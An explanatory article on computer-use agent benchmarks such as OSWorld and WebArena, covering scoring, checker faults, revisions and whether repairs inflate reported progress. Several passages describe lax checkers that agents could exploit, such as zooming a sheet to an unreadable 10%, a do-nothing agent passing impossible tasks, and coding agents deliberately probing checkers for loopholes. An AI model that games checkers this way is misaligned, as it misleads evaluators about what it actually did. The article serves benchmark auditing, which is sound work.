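# Benchmark revisions and reported progress in computer use by AI agents

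## How computer-use benchmarks score an agent, and what a revision changes

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software on a person's behalf. It receives the screen as an image or a text description, then clicks and types until it reports that the task is done. Developers measure these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with a way of scoring an attempt. People quote the success rate, which is the share of tasks that the benchmark records as completed.

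Much of the story of progress in this field rests on two benchmarks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, published a set of tasks on websites, and Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, followed with a set that covers the whole desktop: browser, spreadsheets, email, image editing, the terminal. The best agent that Xie and colleagues tried completed 12.24% of their tasks. Fifteen months later, XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) listed an agent at 60.76%. (XLANG Lab is the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld.)

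But those two figures come from different tests. The later agent was tested on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version that replaced the original OSWorld on 28 July 2025, after the lab had worked through about 300 reported problems with the benchmark. How much that matters depends on which parts of the test the repairs changed, and so on how a task works.

### One task, from instruction to verdict

In one OSWorld task, a user wants help getting rid of "all the tracking things that Amazon might have saved". The user never mentions cookies, so part of the task is working out that the request refers to them.

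Before the agent receives anything, the OSWorld software reads a configuration file written for the task. The file specifies a snapshot, which is a stored copy of a computer's complete state, and the software restores a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) from it. The software then does any set-up the task needs, such as downloading a file, opening an application or turning to page five of a presentation. Xie and colleagues wanted tasks to begin in the middle of somebody's work rather than at a freshly started desktop, and they prepared 302 different starting states.

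The agent then gets the instruction and its first view of the screen. It responds with a line of Python code that, for example, clicks at certain coordinates or presses a key. The virtual machine runs the line and returns a new view, and the cycle repeats. For the Amazon task, the agent might delete the stored entries one by one in the browser's settings, but any other route to the same result is equally acceptable. The cycle stops when the agent issues DONE, issues FAIL to declare the task impossible, or reaches the step limit, which Xie and colleagues set at 15.

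The software then scores the task. It may first save an open file or reopen an application. A function called a getter fetches the evidence, in this case the browser's cookie data, and an evaluator function checks whether the Amazon cookies are gone. If they are, the task scores 1. Some evaluators award a fraction for partial success. The getter and evaluator together make up the checker, the script that inspects the final state or answer and records pass or fail. Some other benchmarks use an AI model instead of a script.

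Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out in its review of OSWorld that an agent is not penalised for reaching the right state through unexpected actions. But any mismatch between the final state and the one the checker's writer had in mind counts against the agent. OSWorld has 134 separate evaluation functions, and the evaluation of each task took about two hours of work. Some functions compare a finished spreadsheet with a reference file, others read an application's settings, and a few fetch live values from the web when the task is marked. Xie and colleagues spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before release, but the 300 problems still emerged.

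### Copied websites and live ones

OSWorld has 369 tasks. Eight of them need Google Drive, which often fails to initialise when the network address changes. On the project page, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, the maintainers allow testers to drop those eight and run the other 361, so two honestly reported OSWorld scores can have different denominators.

WebArena is larger, with 812 tasks that Zhou and colleagues generated from 241 templates. One template is "create an account on site A identical to mine on site B", with the sites filled in for each task. Zhou and colleagues built copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site, a shop-management system, a map and English Wikipedia, and filled them with data from the real sites. Any tester can host the copies and reset them to the same starting state. They avoided live sites because these block automated visitors and change their content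 without notice, and either problem spoils a comparison between agents tested months apart.

For WebArena tasks that ask for an answer, the checker compares the agent's reply with a reference answer in one of three ways. It tests whether the reply matches the reference exactly, contains it, or has the same meaning as judged by a language model. The last method can accept both "2h58min" and "2 hour 58 minutes". For tasks that require changing something on the site, a program examines the site itself. If the user wanted to post a question about needing a car in New York, the program finds the latest post and checks whether it is in the right forum and contains the right words.

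He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, instead used 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. They argued that a web agent has to cope with pop-ups, adverts and constant updates in real use. But correct answers on live sites can change, as flight prices do from week to week, and only 22.3% of the tasks have a reference answer they considered stable enough to label "golden". People therefore judged the runs, and an AI model judging from screenshots agreed with them 85.3% of the time.

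A benchmark that uses live websites can change even when nobody revises it. OSWorld's files and applications sit inside a virtual machine, but the machine has an internet connection, and Epoch AI counts about 10% of the tasks as dependent on live data. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section, because many checkers located page elements by their exact position in the page's code. They recommend freezing the environment at release.

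### Tasks meant to be impossible

OSWorld and WebArena both deliberately include tasks that no one can complete. Xie and colleagues collected 30 for OSWorld, 8.1% of the benchmark, in which a real user wanted a feature that the software had dropped or never had. Ten of them concern the image editor GIMP. In one WebArena task, the user asks for a shop's contact number, which the shop's site doesn't give. The correct reply is "N/A" or an equivalent. Zhou and colleagues wanted to test whether an agent would say that the number was unavailable or make one up.

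Some OSWorld tasks are intentionally infeasible, and an agent passes one by issuing FAIL to report that it cannot be done. An agent that issued FAIL on every task would therefore score 8.1%, more than most of the baseline agents scored in the 2024 paper.

### Wrong verdicts

A recorded pass or fail can be wrong in either direction, and sometimes the task itself is at fault.

A false failure is a run in which the agent completed the task but the benchmark recorded a failure. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) used stored actions and screenshots to re-examine 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. In one WebArena run, the agent was asked to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the checker rejected the answer.

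A false pass is a run scored as passed even though the agent did not do the task. Epoch AI's example is an OSWorld task where the user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big to click on and wants to zoom out a little. The sheet opens at 260% zoom, and the checker tests only whether the zoom has decreased, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes.

Broken tasks are ones that no agent can pass as released because the website, the files, the reference answer or the checker is wrong. Dong and colleagues found one in OSWorld that involved reading the battery percentage. The virtual machine has no battery, and the system folder that would report one is empty. To an agent, this looks just like an intentionally infeasible task, which it would pass by reporting the problem. But this task wasn't labelled infeasible, so an agent that correctly reported the problem would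 fail.

False failures and broken tasks lower a success rate, and false passes raise it. Dong and colleagues sampled only recorded failures, so their audit cannot count false passes or determine the net effect.

### What a revision can alter

A revision can change the checker, the reference answer, the instruction, the environment, the set of tasks or the harness (the software around the model in a test: its prompt, permitted actions, step limit and virtual machine). The effect on an unchanged agent's score depends on which of these changed.

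Loosening a checker can only raise the score of a given set of runs, and tightening it can only lower the score. A thorough audit usually does some of each. One XLANG Lab task called for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which had an empty line between them. Some agents also double-spaced the empty line and others left it alone, and the lab decided to accept both. *WebArena Verified* describes an audited release of WebArena from the software company ServiceNow. The release drops the rule that a reply passes if it contains the reference answer somewhere. Zhu and colleagues showed that this rule let agents pass with irrelevant material around the right words. The new checker puts answers into a standard form and compares them according to their type, which can also pass correct answers that previously failed because of their format.

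Correcting a reference answer can also change scores. Epoch AI recalculated one OSWorld task about prices and got 25.27, where the stored answer was 24.93. Correcting the stored answer would give a pass to every agent that calculated correctly and take one away from any agent that made the annotator's mistake. Adding another acceptable answer, as XLANG Lab did for some tasks, can raise a score but not lower it.

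If a revision changes only the checker or the reference answers, testers who kept the run record (the actions, screenshots and outputs of an attempt) can often rescore the old attempt under the new rules, and any difference is then due to the marking alone. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* advertises this sort of offline scoring. Testers have to run the agent again after a change to the instruction or the environment, because it might have acted differently.

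Rewriting a task's instruction mostly helps the agent, because rewrites are usually meant to fix vague wording. In one OSWorld task, a user asks for rental cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checker also requires a pick-up and return time of 12PM, which the user never mentioned. More agents will pass if the instruction states the time. But a clearer instruction can also allow fewer solutions. XLANG Lab added phrases such as "using only built-in features" to some tasks after agents found workarounds that the annotators had not thought of, and an agent that uses an add-on would fail under that wording. *WebArena Verified* adopts a fixed data format with status codes for answers, so an agent that still replied in plain prose could lose marks for correct work.

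(How many OSWorld instructions changed in July 2025 is itself unclear. XLANG Lab wrote that it altered task descriptions only when "absolutely necessary"; Epoch AI reports that the update affected most of them, and that about another 10% have changed since.)

Repairs to the environment tend to raise scores because they make tasks possible again. In one OSWorld task, the agent has to copy a screenshot to the cursor's position in a document. The set-up script positions the cursor by pressing the down arrow eight times. If the word processor is still loading, the key presses have no effect, the cursor sits on the wrong line, and the agent begins with a task that no longer matches its checker. Making the script wait fixes this. Missing fonts and blocked network addresses are similar faults. Replacing one website with another has a less predictable effect on scores. When XLANG Lab moved a task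 from the ticket site SeatGeek to Ticketek because SeatGeek was blocking agents, the new site might have been easier or harder to use than SeatGeek had been when it worked.

Removing, adding or replacing tasks can raise or lower an agent's score, depending on how it does on those tasks. An agent that passes 200 of OSWorld's 369 tasks, but none of the eight that need Google Drive, scores 54.2% on the full set and 55.4% on the 361 tasks left when those eight are removed. Replacing enough tasks creates a new benchmark, such as OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab released in June 2026. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes it as a separate, harder test of 108 long tasks.

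A new benchmark release often changes the harness as well as the tasks, and a new harness can raise or lower scores substantially. Zhou and colleagues first told GPT-4 to stop if it believed a WebArena task was impossible, and it judged 54.9% of the feasible tasks to be impossible. Removing that instruction raised its success rate from 11.70% to 14.41%, even though it then recognised fewer of the tasks that really were impossible. On OSWorld-Verified, XLANG Lab recorded scores from 9.1% to 23.0% for OpenAI's o3, depending on how many steps it allowed, with no task repaired between those two results. Comparing versions without holding the harness fixed can therefore lead readers to credit task repairs or a better model for a gain that came from a longer step limit.

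Benchmark names are not a reliable guide to which version a score comes from. ServiceNow gives its release a separate name and publishes a field-by-field account of what replaced what. XLANG Lab, however, upgraded OSWorld in the same repository, and Epoch AI observes that people still tend to call the upgraded version "OSWorld". A score under that name may come from the original, the July 2025 version, or a later state of the files.

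It is not settled how much of the reported rise in success rates comes from repairs to the benchmarks rather than better agents, or whether scores from before and after a revision can be joined in one trend line. According to Epoch AI's review, repairs create a "spurious appearance of improved model capability" to the extent that they remove needless obstacles. A second view, for which XLANG Lab's account of its repairs is the main source, is that the faults had been hiding what agents could already do, so the repaired test measures their ability more accurately. A third view is that each version is a separate test, and its scores should be compared only with other scores from the same version.

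## The case that repairs inflate reported progress

Epoch AI (2025) announced its review of OSWorld in its November 2025 newsletter, about four months after XLANG Lab's big repair. By then the best scores had risen to nearly 70%. One of Epoch AI's explanations was that some of the rise might have nothing to do with the agents.

They argue that some OSWorld tasks had errors that made them needlessly hard or impossible, which cost marks for agents tested while the errors were in place. XLANG Lab then corrected errors, so agents tested afterwards kept those marks. Anyone who puts the early and late scores on one chart will see a rise and probably attribute all of it to better agents, but part of it would have appeared even if nobody had built a better agent.

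Some made-up numbers may help. Take a benchmark of 100 tasks, ten of them broken. An old agent can do 20% of any set of working tasks and a new agent can do 60%. On the broken version they pass 18 and 54 tasks, and on the repaired version they pass 20 and 60. So the new agent leads by 36 points on one version and 40 on the other. Now suppose the old agent ran only before the repair and the new one only after it. The chart shows a rise from 18 to 60, which is 42 points, and neither version of the test would give a gap that large. (How much of the 42 is spurious depends on which version counts as the proper ruler: six points if it's the original, two if it's the repaired one.)

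Repairs can inflate reported progress because they change the test partway through. A broken task that is never fixed lowers the score of every agent that could have done it, early or late, but the scores still come from the same test. For this reason Epoch AI, while commending the effort to fix errors, calls this kind of editing "a highly atypical practice for non-live benchmarks". Readers know that the makers of a live benchmark refresh its questions on purpose, but they compare a non-live benchmark's scores from different years because they assume its tasks have stayed the same.

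### Two faulty tasks

One of the faulty tasks is the price calculation for which Epoch AI's reviewers got 25.27 but the answer key gives 24.93. The user wants code "to find the medium price (fill empty value with average)". An agent has to realise that "medium" means median, fill the empty cells with the average and take the middle value.

If XLANG Lab corrects the answer key, any agent that already does the task properly will gain one task out of 361, or a little under 0.3 percentage points, without becoming more capable.

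The car-rental task is less clear-cut. The agent has to enter Boston's airport, work out the dates and sort the cars by number of seats, but the checker also requires a time of 12PM, which the task doesn't state. An agent passes if it happens to choose noon but fails if it chooses 10AM, even if its page of results is just as useful.

XLANG Lab could repair this by accepting any time of day or by writing noon into the instruction. Either repair would help agents that could already do the rest of the task. The new instruction would also give later agents information that earlier ones had to guess, and a chart of scores wouldn't show that difference.

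Rewording may matter more than one would expect, because Epoch AI's reviewers were surprised by how often the hardest part of a task was working out what the user meant. In one task, the user wants "the first textbox" on three slides aligned to the right, the centre and the left, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, several boxes form a single group, so it isn't obvious what the "first textbox" is. One reviewer thought the instruction was fatally ambiguous. The other's best guess, to align the text in the top box of each group, was the intended answer.

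If XLANG Lab spelled that out, agents would do the same clicking but would no longer have to guess. They would probably score higher, partly because the task had become easier, so the change would be hard to describe as only the removal of an error. The reviewers themselves regard some ambiguity as realistic, since people give assistants vague instructions and want them to guess well.

### How Epoch AI counted the errors

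One of the review's two authors classified every task by whether it had serious errors and whether an agent could do it from a terminal or with scripts instead of the mouse. The other author gave a second opinion on a random sample. Unless they note otherwise, their percentages are the rates at which both agreed.

Epoch AI judged that about 10% of the tasks, or roughly 36, had errors serious enough to make them invalid. The 10% of instructions edited after July 2025 and the 10% of tasks that depend on live data are separate counts, and Epoch AI doesn't say how far the three groups overlap.

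Some of the invalid tasks have wrong answers or badly set checkers, and others have instructions that don't ask the agent to do anything. In one, the user complains that Chrome always opens a certain website and ends with "What should I do?" The user seems to want advice, but the benchmark scores the state of the machine, so an agent that only gives advice fails. Another task refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list", and the reviewers couldn't find anything that clearly matched that description. They add that an error rate of 10% is normal for an AI benchmark.

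The 36 or so invalid tasks that the reviewers counted can't explain a jump in July, though, because the reviewers examined OSWorld after the July repair. The repair missed these errors or perhaps created them. If XLANG Lab fixes them one by one, the fixes will inflate later progress, because later agents will gain marks that earlier agents couldn't get.

Dong and colleagues' audit also suggests that many faults remained. It included 57 recorded failures from three agents' runs on OSWorld-Verified. Two AI models from different companies labelled every run, and people reviewed all cases where the models disagreed, plus a sample of the rest. Dong and colleagues concluded that eight of the 57 were false failures and two more came from broken tasks, or 17.5% in total. With so few runs, the 95% interval is wide, from about 10% to 29%.

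Zhu and colleagues estimated that website changes had lowered the score of UI-TARS, an open-source agent, by 28 percentage points in the Chrome section of the original OSWorld. That supports the first step of the argument, that faults lower scores. But the 13 broken tasks make up 28% of the section's 46, so the estimate implies that the agent would have passed all 13 had they worked. Those tasks are also worth only about 3.5 points on the full 369-task benchmark.

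### Which errors actually inflate a trend

Epoch AI's claim covers only the errors that made tasks too hard. Fixing an error that made a task too easy, like the spreadsheet checker that accepts any reduction in zoom, lowers later scores. Epoch AI doesn't say how much of its 10% is of each kind, and the balance may also differ between benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues estimated that loose marking in WebArena overstated agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%, so tightening it would make progress look smaller than it was.

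The date a fault appeared also matters. If the wrong median price has been in OSWorld since its release, any 2024 agent that did the calculation properly lost marks, and correcting the price favours later agents. A website redesign in early 2025, however, did not affect agents tested in 2024, because the task still worked when they used the site. If XLANG Lab later adapts the checker to the new design, and the new site is about as easy to use as the old one, later agents face the same conditions as the 2024 agents did, and a comparison between 2024 and late 2025 is fair on that task. The repair would mislead only someone whose comparison starts in the months when the task was broken.

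Leaving a benchmark like OSWorld alone would hold the median-price task steady, but not the roughly 10% of tasks that use live data, which weakens the case against editing. In one of these tasks, the agent has to find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor for next weekend. Epoch AI points out that changes to the site's structure would make this task unsolvable. If nobody edits it, agents' scores can fall without the agents getting worse.

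### Edits without a version number

XLANG Lab named and dated the July 2025 revision and published a log of the fixes. Readers can therefore separate scores from before and after 28 July 2025 and treat both sets with suspicion. Researchers can also run the same agent on both versions and measure the difference in its scores.

The edits since then are harder to account for. XLANG Lab made them within roughly four months and didn't give the edited version a new name, so agents tested in August and in November may have received different instructions. Epoch AI could identify the version it reviewed only as "a recent version of the main repository".

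These edits are silent in that scores aren't labeled with the version of the task files that produced them, although the files are public and a determined reader can compare them. They therefore make a trend less reliable than one announced revision of the same total size would. An announced revision may cause a jump in scores, but readers know where to look for it. If XLANG Lab makes the same changes a few at a time, scores may rise gradually over several months, much as they would if the agents were steadily improving. Correcting for this would require knowing the exact state of the files for each score and estimating the effect of each batch of edits.

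The closest evidence on labelled and unlabelled changes comes from outside computer use. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) rescored stored runs from τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, under different versions of its marking code and task criteria. When the maintainers changed the marking of the banking tasks, they warned that old and new scores were not comparable and published the results before and after. The change moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth, but the warning and published results let readers see why.

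They were less careful with the airline tasks. They changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks and listed the fixes, but did not warn readers about comparing new scores with old ones. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 old runs, 77 verdicts changed. The effect on individual models' scores ranged from a 7-point drop to a 2.5-point rise, and two models swapped places in the ranking.

The airline result supports the worry about unlabelled changes more than the worry about inflation, because the largest change was a drop. Liu recommends that every score come with the exact version of the marking code and task data, and that maintainers who rescore old runs publish the changes task by task. Repairs could still change scores, but readers would know when this had happened.

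### How much Epoch AI concedes

Epoch AI reports that scores on OSWorld rose from less than 10% to almost 70%, and says it is fair to attribute much of this to better computer use. It doesn't attribute the rest to repairs alone. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and in another 30% an agent can replace much of the intended mouse use with terminal commands and Python scripts. An agent may therefore have gained points by getting better at code, or at guessing what an instruction means, without getting better at operating programs through the screen.

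The reviewers didn't run the same agent on OSWorld before and after a repair, so they don't know how many points the repairs added. They can't work this out from their error count, because the number of points lost to an error depends on the agent. For example, an agent that can't calculate a median will fail the price task whether the answer key is right or wrong.

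## The case that repairs recover ability that faulty tests hid

OSWorld was changing before anyone repaired it, though Epoch AI compares a repaired benchmark with one that would otherwise have stayed the same. In the fifteen months after OSWorld's release, according to XLANG Lab, websites redesigned their pages, blocked automated visitors and dropped features that tasks depended on. Agents then failed those tasks however capable they were. The maintainers think a neglected benchmark gives a weaker and more chaotic signal over time, so leaving it alone also distorts a trend.

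The made-up benchmark of 100 tasks leads to a different conclusion if its faults appear late. Suppose every task worked in 2024, when the old agent scored 20, and website changes then broke ten of them before the new agent was tested in 2025. Without repairs, the new agent scores 54, which is 34 points above the old agent. Repairing the benchmark raises that score to 60 and shows the full 40-point gap that a working test would measure.

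XLANG Lab distinguishes OSWorld faults caused by a changing environment from gaps in the original annotation, such as vague instructions and solutions the annotators never thought of. The annotation gaps dated from April 2024, so the reason to fix them is that agents were completing tasks without getting credit, not that the benchmark had decayed.

### The July 2025 revision

XLANG Lab had been fixing problems piecemeal since the benchmark's release. In 2025 it collected complaints through every channel it could find, and by its own count received about 300 about the benchmark's 369 tasks. A team of about ten people spent roughly two months checking the complaints and making repairs.

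Five of the organisations that sent reports build agents tested on OSWorld: OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance (which makes UI-TARS), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Simular (Agent S). The others were HUD, which runs a platform for evaluating agents, and the Data Intelligence Lab at the University of Hong Kong. Agent developers are well placed to find faults because they run the tasks repeatedly and read through the failures, but they also have an interest in which faults get fixed.

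According to XLANG Lab, most people who found a fault had no reason to report it. They used their own version of the environment, and some modified tasks to get higher scores. The original OSWorld was therefore never quite one fixed test, even while its official files stayed the same. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025), a note on how the company tested its agent, documents a small example. OpenAI used XLANG Lab's virtual machine but had the dock, the strip of application icons, on the right of the screen instead of the left, because it had found that this improved performance.

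### What was wrong with the tasks

Website changes broke some checkers and some tasks. Many checkers read a page's underlying code to see whether the agent had reached the right result, so a redesign could make them reject correct work. XLANG Lab rewrote some of them to check the page's address instead and accept approximate matches. One task required exporting results from speedtest.net, a site that measures internet connections, as a CSV file (a table in plain text). The site removed the export feature, so better checking couldn't fix that task.

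Other sites worked for people but not for agents. Some showed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, while Steam timed out and NBA.com refused visitors from certain regions. XLANG Lab added a setting to route a task's traffic through a proxy, an intermediary server with a different network address. On the project page, Xie and colleagues explain how testers can use a proxy to keep websites from identifying their agents as bots, which can lower the agents' scores. Before this repair, an agent's score depended partly on where its tester's computer was.

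Booking tasks expire as availability changes. One task required a reservation at Albion Basin, which had become unavailable, so XLANG Lab changed the location to Diamond. It also extended booking periods from four months to at least eight so that agents would be more likely to find a vacancy.

The vague instructions had been there from the beginning. XLANG Lab's examples include "Fill all blank cells", which could mean every empty cell in a spreadsheet or only those in the table. Epoch AI later quoted what appears to be the repaired version of the same task, which specifies cells B1:E30.

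Some checkers were too strict and rejected a spreadsheet over a dollar sign in a currency column, or a formula that was written differently from the reference but gave the same result. In another task, the instruction to join two CSV files didn't specify what to do with the second file's header row, so XLANG Lab decided to give full marks for any sensible way of joining them.

Changes like these fit the maintainers' argument well, because the agent had done what the user asked. Partial credit fits it less clearly. XLANG Lab replaced pass-or-fail marking in one of its document checkers with a score between 0 and 1. It also changed an e-book checker to average scores instead of multiplying them, which had allowed one bad result to cancel out the others. An agent that got half of a document right might have scored 0 before the revision and 0.5 after. The new score is more informative, but the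 agent still hasn't finished the document.

Start-up timing caused another group of failures, like the misplaced cursor in the screenshot task, so XLANG Lab made the set-up script wait for files to open. The lab's move to Amazon's cloud had also made LibreOffice, the office software in many of the tasks, take a minute to open the first time. To fix this, the team cut the virtual machine's stored image from 50GB to 25GB and adjusted the disk settings. Agents tested on other machines in 2024 had never faced this delay, so removing it gave later agents no advantage over them.

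### The same machines for everyone

OSWorld's first testers mostly ran it with VMware, a program that simulates a computer on the tester's own machine. A full run could take more than ten hours, and XLANG Lab noticed that scores varied with the speed of the hardware. In the summer of 2024, the lab added a version that could run 8 or 16 simulated computers on one server. For the 2025 revision, the lab moved to machines rented from Amazon Web Services, where it can run 50 at once and finish in under an hour.

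The change sped up testing and made agents easier to compare, because they could be tested on the same kind of machine. XLANG Lab also moved the tasks' downloadable files from Google Drive to Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Google Drive had temporarily blocked downloads for everyone when too many people fetched the files, which disrupted tests for reasons unrelated to the agents.

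The lab then ran the agents itself. OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't published all the software around their agents, so the lab wrote its own, drawing on the companies' examples and an earlier project called Computer Agent Arena. Its scores may differ from those the companies would have got with their own set-ups. But the lab put the run records online, so outsiders can check the verdicts, as Dong and colleagues did in their audit.

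(XLANG Lab also has an agent of its own in the comparison, OpenCUA, and two of OpenCUA's developers helped to run the tests. The public run records are some protection against favouritism here.)

CoAct-1 came top at launch, with 60.76%. Agent S2.5 scored 56.0% and GTA1 scored 53.1%, both using OpenAI's o3. These three are frameworks, which combine several components or models, typically one to plan and another to find the right place on the screen. Claude Sonnet 4, a general model working without such a framework, scored 43.9%. The best score for o3 by itself was 23.0%, or 33 points less than Agent S2.5 achieved with it on the same repaired tasks. (Scores have since risen much further: Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official table, had Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026.)

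XLANG Lab described the launch results as a "dramatic upward shift" that demonstrated accelerating progress. The results don't support that claim, because the earlier scores came from unrepaired tasks, often on other machines and with other step limits. The shift therefore reflects both better agents and a changed test. On the project page, Xie and colleagues more cautiously advise comparing results from the latest version with the new results.

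### Checkers first, instructions only if necessary

When a task had a real fault, the maintainers usually changed only the checker. They wanted to alter the tasks as little as possible and "maintain score continuity", and they edited instructions only when they saw no alternative.

An agent never sees the checker, so if only the checker changes, the agent faces the same task as before. But scores published before and after the change may not be comparable.

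In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, and the benchmark's checkers gave it a score of 55.9%. Two researchers then reviewed the recorded failures and agreed that the agent had completed the task in 34 of them. In one, the agent set Chrome's language to Korean with terminal commands instead of the browser's menus. In another, it had to name a photo after the mountain pictured. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", which was not on the checker's list, although "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg" were.

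If XLANG Lab changed the checkers to accept all 34, this agent's score would rise to about 65.3% on the same runs. The maintainers could fairly reply that 65.3% had been the right figure all along, since the agent already had the ability. But a chart that put 65.3% beside an older agent's score under the strict checkers would exaggerate the progress between them if those checkers had also rejected correct runs by the older agent.

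The figure of 34 warrants a little caution because Cui and colleagues had some interest in finding false failures. They were testing an AI system for judging runs, and the share of its "success" verdicts that were correct rose from 79.2% under the benchmark's labels to 94.0% under their own. However, they kept the benchmark's verdict whenever the two researchers disagreed.

### How many instructions changed

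If XLANG Lab followed its rule, it should have reworded a minority of the instructions. But Epoch AI writes in its full review that the July 2025 release updated most of the instructions and most of the evaluation functions. In a shorter newsletter, it writes only that the update "changed most tasks", a weaker claim because a task can change while its instruction stays the same.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Most of 361 tasks means at least 181. If each of the 300 or so reports led to one rewording at most, XLANG Lab would have had to reword an instruction in response to about 60% of them. That isn't what one would expect from a team that "primarily modified only the evaluators". (One report could have covered several tasks, though, and the team may also have edited instructions that nobody had complained about.)

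The move from Google Drive may explain some of the disagreement. A task's configuration file contains the instruction and the links to any files the task downloads, and XLANG Lab had to change those links when it moved the files. Anyone comparing the configuration files from before and after the revision would find changes in a great many tasks, even where the instructions were identical. This would fit the newsletter's wording but not the full review's. It's only a guess, because Epoch AI doesn't explain how it arrived at "most".

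XLANG Lab reworded some instructions. It lists several kinds of additions, including file formats, exact paths, measurements and date ranges, and the cell range B1:E30 looks like one of them. But neither the lab's announcement nor Epoch AI's two articles give a count, and the maintainers' stated policy, "only when absolutely necessary", doesn't provide one either. The fix log is a public spreadsheet and the repository keeps old versions of its files, so comparing the instruction line in each file before and after 28 July 2025 would show how many the lab reworded.

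A more recent repair is documented more clearly. *ScienceCUA* (2026) describes a corrected version of ScienceBoard, a benchmark of tasks in scientific software. The correction removed one task, leaving 168, and revised 37 others, about a fifth of the remaining tasks. Fifteen revisions addressed ambiguous instructions, 12 addressed errors in the task or its answer, and 10 addressed checkers that were too restrictive. An appendix describes each revision.

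Rewording a benchmark's instructions can change scores a lot. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, rewrote OSWorld instructions to state what the checkers tested for, while trying not to give away the solution. They ran each task three times with each wording. GPT-5's average success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, Kimi 2.5's from 50.8% to 55.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 70.2% to 73.1%.

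XLANG Lab's rewording was probably less thorough than that of Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, who worked from the checkers' own code and set out to remove any mismatch. The gains they found therefore don't show how much the July edits raised scores. The size of the gain also depended on the agent, with GPT-5 gaining more than three times as many points as Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5 could operate the software well enough to do the extra tasks once the wording made clear what the checker required.

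### Who reports the errors

Developers have a good reason to inspect a run when their agent fails a task. If the agent did the work and the checker rejected it, reporting the fault will raise the agent's score. They have little reason to inspect a pass, and reporting a false one would lose the agent a point. Developers will therefore tend to report faults that lower scores more often than faults that raise them, even if everyone is honest.

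XLANG Lab's list of repairs includes about a dozen improvements to checkers. Most make the checker more tolerant of variation in colours, fonts, units or margins, or of small differences between images. A few, such as better handling of upper and lower case, could make it either more tolerant or stricter. None clearly stops agents from passing with wrong work. The revision process would probably miss faults like the one Epoch AI found after the revision, in which a spreadsheet checker accepts any reduction in zoom.

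People usually find false passes only by looking for them. Zhu and colleagues ran a do-nothing agent on τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark that Liu studied. The agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, because those tasks were impossible by design and the checker only confirmed that nothing had changed. A company reviewing its own agent's failures would never have found these false passes.

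So the reports were probably one-sided. That would be a serious problem if OSWorld also had many false passes that nobody mentioned, because the repair would then have corrected the errors that lowered scores and left the ones that raised them. But Cui and colleagues also reviewed every run that the OSWorld-Verified checkers had passed, and they found no false passes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone had about 200 passes. Finding no false passes in 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, or three tasks, while the same agent had 34 false failures.

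This is fairly strong evidence in the maintainers' favour, especially as the audit came after they had loosened the checkers. If they had loosened them too far, the audit should have found some bad work among the passes. Instead, the repaired benchmark still scored this agent too low. The reporting may be lopsided because the errors are too. It is easy to write a checker that rejects a valid solution, but an agent that fails a desktop task rarely leaves the machine in a state that looks like success.

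This evidence is incomplete, however, because a lax checker produces a false pass only when an agent does something wrong that the checker accepts. If an agent sensibly zooms out from 260% to 100%, it passes legitimately, and an audit of its runs won't reveal that the checker would also have accepted 10%. Another agent might exploit the weakness, particularly if its developers had trained it against the same checkers.

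In *OSWorld 2.0*, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe searching the successor benchmark for valid answers that a checker would reject and for loopholes that would let wrong answers pass. They used manual review, trial runs by agents, and tests in which a coding agent tried to trick the checker. The July 2025 revision depended much more on what other people chose to report.

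## The case for treating each version as a separate test

One view is that a repaired benchmark is a new test, so scores from before and after the repair don't belong on one scale, and a score of 60% means little until the reader knows which version it came from. People who think repairs inflate progress and people who think repairs uncover hidden ability both put these scores on one scale, but disagree about which ones are misleading.

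The main argument for treating each version as a separate test is that a repair changes different agents' scores by different amounts, so old scores can't be corrected by adding the same number of points to each. Faulty tasks lower a strong agent's score more than a weak one's. WebArena is a good example because researchers have counted many of its errors and ServiceNow has rebuilt it as a separate release with its own version records.

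### The errors in WebArena

For *WebChoreArena*, Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote 532 new, deliberately tedious tasks for WebArena's websites. To find the highest score an agent could get on the original tasks, they first excluded the map site, which had stopped returning search results in April 2025. That left 684 tasks. They then reviewed by hand the 229 tasks failed by all three of the agents they compared, which used the open-source framework BrowserGym with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro respectively.

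They judged 134 of the 229 to be faulty. In 75, the annotation was wrong or the instruction was ambiguous, and in the other 59 the marking was faulty. For example, one task asks the agent to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The reference answer is that the site can't sort by rating and the category has too many products. An agent that bought a product with a 100% rating failed. A common marking fault was requiring an exact match with the reference answer without telling the agent to reply with only the answer.

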